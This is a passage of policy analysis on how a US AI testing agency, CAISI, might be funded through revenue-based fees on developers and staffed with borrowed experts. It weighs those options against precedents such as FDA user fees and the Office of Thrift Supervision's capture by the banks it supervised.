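Fees can fund much of a regulator's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is a little under $1 billion a year, and by law it must recover nearly all of this from the companies it regulates, except for some excluded work. In fiscal 2026, the Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs.

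AI developers could afford a similar levy. A rate of 0.2% on combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $100 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the Great American draft, would pay $1 million. CAISI could then offer salaries closer to those at AI laboratories without taking money from other science programmes.

The agency would still depend on Congress if it charged fees. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years. In September it extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge chemical companies, but only until 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

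Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies it regulates, especially if there are only a few. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its money from the savings banks it supervised, with more than a tenth of its revenue coming from Washington Mutual. Banks could switch regulators by changing their legal form, so the office had a reason to be lenient. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

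A voluntary testing scheme with a fee for each test would have the same weakness, because a developer that disliked a result could withhold both its next model and the fee. A compulsory levy based on revenue would be much safer, because the developer would pay the same whether it passed, failed or refused to take part.

Companies that pay also tend to want faster service. The fees that drug companies pay the FDA came with target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Faster approval also benefited patients. A fee deal for AI should probably set deadlines for starting a test and giving the developer a first answer, but let the testers ask for more time if they find something alarming.

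### Borrowed people

Borrowing staff is cheaper than hiring them. Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and the June order directed the federal personnel office to expand short-term hiring of cybersecurity specialists through its Tech Force programme. Another federal scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but not from companies, and those staff can stay on their own employer's payroll.

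Short postings bring in people who know how current models work, but they also worsen the revolving-door problem because testers leave sooner. CAISI would need enough permanent staff to check the temporary testers' work and to remember why it changed earlier tests.

Lending staff can also weaken the agency that lends them. According to CNA, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director to help manage CAISI about six months before The Information reported the plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. The move might give the White House expert advice without its having to ask Congress for new posts. But CAISI, which has only $10 million in funding, would lose much of its leadership, and whoever writes the officials' performance reviews would have some influence over their findings, even if Commerce still paid them.

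The Super Intelligence Force seems to rely entirely on borrowed staff. The White House has released few details about it, and it had no public budget by the start of December. Its leaders already draw salaries from other agencies, so its direct costs may be small. This arrangement is enough to write a report in 120 days, but not to test models or follow up on incidents for years. An older law generally bars an agency that has existed for more than a year from spending money without specific approval from Congress. If the law applies to the task force, the task force will need that approval by October 2027.
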